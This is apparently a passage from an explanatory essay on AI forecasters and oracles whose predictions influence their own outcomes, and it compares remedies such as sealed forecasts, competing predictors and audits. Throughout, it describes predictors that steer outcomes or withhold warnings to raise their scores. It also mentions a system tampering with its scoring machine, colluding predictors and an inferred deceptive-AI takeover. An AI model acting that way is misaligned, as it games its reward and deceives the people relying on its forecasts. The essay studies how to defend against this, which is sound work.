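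Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, compare an ordinary stock forecaster with a counterfactual oracle by drawing arrows from causes to effects. For the ordinary forecaster, arrows lead from the answer to the company's fate and from there to the reward. If people trust its forecast that a share will be worthless in a week, the forecast could bankrupt the company and earn the full reward. The counterfactual oracle's reward depends on a version of the world where nobody read the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the company's fate in that world.

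Sealing also solves the problem of withheld warnings. On the road with a 90 percent chance of a jam, a predictor scored on published forecasts did best by saying 85 percent, which kept drivers on the road. A counterfactual oracle does best by saying 90 percent, because it is scored only on sealed forecasts, which divert nobody. When its warnings are published, drivers divert and about half of the predicted jams don't happen. The operator must not count those against it. Holtman (2021) notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask an oracle about future risks generally want self-defeating predictions.

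The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with its forecast sealed therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error on sealed forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network got no feedback on published forecasts. An operator could study the published forecasts separately to learn how readers respond, as long as the results never affected the oracle's reward.

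A short scoring window reduces the drawbacks of sealing forecasts. If an operator seals 5 percent of its ten-year forecasts, users can't see those answers for ten years, and no one can tell how good the oracle is until then. A service that forecasts Bitcoin every five minutes makes 288 forecasts a day. Sealing 5 percent of them produces about 14 scores a day and leaves users without a forecast for about 72 minutes, usually five minutes at a time. In just under a year, sealing would give the service as many scored forecasts as Turtel and colleagues used to train their model.

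People still can't benefit from a sealed forecast, because the operator can release it only after the five minutes are over, when everyone knows the result. Under this scheme, the operator can't score any forecast that people can use.

Brief sealing also leaves the effects of earlier forecasts in place. If readers take an hour to react, much of what they do during a sealed five minutes is a response to forecasts published before it. The sealed answer can't affect its own score, but a predictor whose habits change slowly could still benefit from how its earlier forecasts affected readers, as in the Q-learning test by Krueger and colleagues. Sealing several hours of forecasts in a row and scoring only the last would reduce this, but it would withhold far more forecasts from readers.

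People who receive no answer may also ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect users to rephrase important questions until they get a reply. They also imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast leaves out the effect of people reading its own answer but includes the effect of people reading the other's, and the only answers that are stable for both are fixed points. If each company independently sealed 5 percent of its answers, the other's forecast would be public in 95 percent of the cases used to score each oracle. A comment on the forum post points to a remedy in which all the companies use the same random draw, so that their answers are sealed at the same time.

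Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, objected that the score comes from a physical machine, which a capable system might tamper with. A model that tries to match the outcome and a model that tries to get a good score from the machine behave identically in training until one of them tampers with it.

### A forecast for each possible reaction

A predictor could instead give the chance of the outcome for each way its readers might react. Boeken and colleagues call this a *conditional forecast*, which gives the probability of an outcome Y for each value of another variable A, such as the policy officials choose. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

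The target is *forecast-invariant* if

P(Y | A, after publishing F) = P(Y | A),

which means that once the reaction A is fixed, the published forecast F makes no further difference. In the Covid-19 example where no single forecast could be accurate, a conditional forecast can be. It gives a 100 percent chance of many cases without social distancing and a 0 percent chance with it.

Boeken and colleagues' main existence result is that someone who knows which variables affect which others, but not how strongly, can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if A blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

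This is hard to achieve when the possible reactions are detailed or numerous. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a diner who asks how each nearby restaurant would turn out. A pessimistic forecast for one of them could lead the diner to order something cheap there, so the forecast still affects the meal once the restaurant is fixed. For a share price, A would have to include every trade that readers make in response, and a forecast of the closing price given all the afternoon's trades would be of little use at noon.

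The condition could also be the published number. The newspaper's AI could privately tell an editor the chance of a bank run after each forecast the paper might print. If forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once printed, the editor could print 10. This leaves the decision to someone who can consider the depositors, provided the AI reports these chances honestly.

The weakness of this approach is that the forecaster can still lie, as the factory advisor did about repair A. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about the reactions that can occur after publication, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about those that can't. The advisor's report was only observationally correct.

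Ordinary proper scoring rules don't guarantee even observational correctness if readers can react to a forecast in any way. For example, their reaction might make the outcome hard to predict whenever the forecast is close to correct, and easy to predict otherwise.

One solution from Boeken and colleagues is to score the predictor mainly on how well things turn out for the client, and add an accuracy score too small to justify a worse choice. In the factory example, the operator could give one point for a running machine and up to half a point for accuracy. Repair A is worth 0.55 points more than B on average, so no gain in accuracy could make recommending B score higher. The operator has to know which results are better and the smallest possible difference in value between two actions.

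### Scoring only the mismatch

Their other solution is to drop the score's deduction for uncertainty, which is the source of the incentive, and penalise only the mismatch. One outcome can't show how uncertain an event was, but several outcomes under the same forecast can. If n comparable events all had a forecast of p, and a fraction p̂ of them happened, then

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

is an estimate of the squared mismatch that is right on average for any n of at least two. The operator uses it as a penalty.

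In the crowdfunding example, forecasts of 90 percent lead to a true chance of 82 percent and an average penalty of 0.0064, while honest forecasts of 80 percent have an average penalty of zero, so exaggerating now only loses points. This method suits short windows because a service that answers a similar question every five minutes soon collects comparable outcomes. There may be no comparable outcomes for an election or the failure of a particular bank.

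All three accurate forecasts in the bank example have zero mismatch, so this penalty gives the predictor no reason to prefer one over another. The proof also assumes that the predictor knows the true chances. A less certain predictor would expect smaller penalties on events it understands well, so it could still gain by steering people towards those events.

### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues propose in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the client choose an action at random, giving every action a nonzero probability, and divide the predictor's score by the probability of the chosen action.

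Suppose the factory manager tries the higher-rated repair 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent of the time. A score from the unlikely choice is then multiplied by twenty to make up for its rarity. On average, the advisor receives the full score for both predictions, whichever repair looks better. Honest reports bring an expected total of 0.52 + 0.905 = 1.425 points. Falsely rating repair A at 4 percent now lowers that total by 0.627 points and brings no benefit.

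This requires the manager to sometimes try B when it will almost certainly fail. At a rate of 5 percent, about 28 more machines in every thousand stay broken. She could try B only once in a thousand breakdowns, but the advisor would then wait a thousand breakdowns, on average, for a single score weighted a thousandfold. Some actions can't be chosen at random at all. A hospital, for example, couldn't end life support at random to check a prognosis. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that people often can't commit themselves to a sufficiently bad action and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

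A later paper by the same researchers, *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (2014), also considers a client who asks a single expert only for a recommendation. It shows that clients with a wide range of preferences can learn their best action this way.

Random choice works when one person makes the decision. An operator can't make thousands of traders choose at random after reading a forecast, but it can use sealing to randomly decide whether they get to read one.

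### Audits

Chan keeps the ordinary score and adds a penalty for being caught in a misreport. In the model, the chance of being caught grows with the distance between the forecast and p\*, the event's chance without influence. If the expected penalty is k(p − p\*)² points on the scale used here, and k is large enough to keep the best forecast below certainty, that forecast is

p = p\* + α(2p\* − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α).

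For the crowdfunding campaign, the best forecast falls from 90 percent with no audit to about 81.1 percent when k is 10 and 80.1 percent when k is 100. When k is 10, exaggerating to 90 percent would lose the forecaster an average of 0.1 points, about eight times what it gains. No finite penalty brings the best forecast to exactly 80 percent. Paying the forecaster a fixed amount would, because only the audit part of the pay would then depend on the forecast.

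The auditor needs a good idea of p\*, the same number the client wanted from the forecaster. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and doesn't know how an audit could penalize an algorithm. Developers could deduct points during training, but they would need an honest forecast for comparison. A sealed forecast might supply one.

Audits also work poorly with short windows. If the operator scores a forecast after five minutes but takes a week to investigate it, the predictor's reward isn't final for a week. A predictor whose objective counted only the five-minute score would ignore any penalty from the audit. However, auditors who can see trading records could look for influence through actions as well as false reports.

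### Predictors that compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* cancels the gain from a more certain outcome by comparing predictors with one another. With two predictors, the first one's score is

S₁ = s(p₁, outcome) − s(p₂, outcome),

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, and the second predictor's score is the same number with the sign reversed. With more predictors, each one's score is its own result minus the average of the others'. A more predictable outcome helps everyone equally, so it drops out of the difference.

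Suppose two predictors forecast the crowdfunding campaign and the operator publishes their average. One says 80 percent and the other exaggerates to 90. The public sees 85 percent, and the true chance becomes 81 percent. The exaggerator is off by 9 percentage points and its rival by only 1, so the exaggerator loses about 0.016 points to its rival on average. A lone predictor gained 0.012 points by the same exaggeration.

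The paper's theorems are about conditional forecasts. In the factory example, two advisors now rate both repairs, and the manager judges each repair by the more favourable of its two ratings. Both advisors honestly rate B at 5 percent.

| First advisor's rating of A | Second advisor's rating of A | Repair chosen | First advisor's expected score | Second advisor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
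| 60% | 60% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 60% | A | −0.627 | +0.627 |
| 4% | 4% | B | 0 | 0 |

The lie no longer works unless both advisors tell it, and then either one could gain 0.627 points by telling the truth. Overrating B doesn't help either, because an advisor who rated it at 95 percent would get it chosen but lose 1.62 points to an honest rival.

If all the predictors know the true chances and each maximises its own score, then in every equilibrium the client takes the best action and every predictor reports honestly on that action. In an equilibrium, no predictor could raise its score by changing only its own report. The paper also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve this result, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

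The client can handle a long list of actions by asking about two halves of the list, keeping the better half and repeating, which takes ten comparisons for a thousand actions. Predictors have no reason to lie about the actions she rejects, but little reason to be accurate about them. If she wants honest forecasts for some of those too, she can choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable, without risking a disastrous one.

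The experiments used the eight-action simulated decision-maker that a lone model had learned to steer. In one version of the competition, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, the researcher randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two differing predictions. Both versions prevented the steering, while the model's accuracy over all eight actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

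When a model had already learned to steer outcomes, competition between differing predictions removed this behavior faster and more thoroughly than blocking the gradient did. It also did better than competition with an identical copy, but that difference was not statistically significant. All the results come from one small artificial environment.

The assumption of equal information matters because a better-informed advisor can gain by being dishonest. Suppose the second advisor mistakenly rates B at 50 percent and the manager averages the ratings. The first advisor, who knows that rating is wrong, can rate A at 0 percent and B at 12. The averages are then 30 percent for A and 31 for B, so the manager chooses B, and the first advisor beats the second by about 0.40 points. If the first advisor had been honest, the manager would have chosen A and the advisor's expected score would have been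 zero. Judging each repair by its more favourable rating prevents this particular trick. The differing predictions in the experiment didn't lead to dishonesty, but they came from a single model.

Two predictors can't both gain points by colluding, because their scores add up to zero. But as the last row of the table shows, a shared lie doesn't lower either score. If both had an outside reason to favour B, such as a commission, only the chance to gain points by betraying the other would keep them honest, and two copies of the same model might not act on it. With three or more advisors and averaged ratings, every advisor may underrate the best action, and none of them can correct the average alone. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that the advisors will be honest if they can form coalitions, since all the others can join forces against one who lies. In this case, cooperation can help the client.

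Competition between predictors can increase the reward for influencing outcomes through actions, because a predictor gains most by secretly arranging an event its rival thinks unlikely. Comparing forecasters with the crowd has the same effect.

### Predictors that ignore their own effect

Sealing forecasts is a way to train a predictor to answer as if nobody will read it. Holtman proposes building that assumption into the program. The oracle works out its answer using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, then shows them the answer anyway, so no forecast has to be withheld. But if people never see a blank screen, the oracle has no data on how they respond to one. Holtman suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

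Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask whether users could remove a language model's incentive to influence outcomes through the situation they describe to it. They treat the model as predicting what someone would observe in the world described, so the description could specify that nobody looks at the model's output.

Their main objection is that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor. A model told that people ignored its output might infer a strange cause, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, and predict what would follow from that. They therefore suggest describing people who had promised in advance to ignore the output if a random number generator produced a certain result, and then specifying that it did. The model might still infer that someone had tampered with the generator.

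Other AI systems create the same problem as Rubi and Johannes's second oracle, because even if nobody reads this model's forecast, people may read another model's prediction of that forecast. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the description probably has to exclude powerful AI. That could work for a question about a research problem. But if such systems did much of the Bitcoin trading, the price in a world without them would be a poor guide to the real price over the next five minutes.

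Another option is to ask only about the past, which a forecast can't change. The model might still treat its own existence as evidence and favour versions of history that lead to its creation. This approach also can't answer questions about the future, such as what will happen this evening.

The most direct approach would be to build a predictor that never takes its own influence into account. Rubi and Johannes call this property *consequence-blindness*. They consider it ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and know of no training method that makes it more likely. Hubinger and colleagues add that it is hard to define, because a forecast can affect its outcome through readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, and through similar models that reason the same way.

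### The remedies compared

If a predictor can place trades or send messages, none of these scoring methods stops it from making its forecast come true, even if the forecast is sealed.

| Remedy | What it needs | Influence it addresses | Usable within the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecasts | An unpredictable draw, a secure automatic score, and no other oracle answering the same question | By report | Published forecasts yes, sealed ones no |
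| Conditional forecasts | A variable that captures every relevant reaction, and a way to keep untested forecasts honest | By report | Yes |
| Scoring only the mismatch | Several comparable outcomes and a well-informed predictor | By report, except the choice among fixed points | Yes |
| Randomised choice | One decision-maker who will sometimes take a bad action | By report, through that person's choice | Yes, but she must sometimes ignore it |
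| Audits | A good estimate of the chance without influence | By report, and by action if auditors check for it | Yes, but the final reward comes later |
| Competing predictors | Equal information and no collusion | By report, while possibly rewarding action more | Yes |
| Ignoring its own effect | A reliable way to build or train such a predictor | By report | Yes for current questions, no if it can predict only the past or a world without AI |
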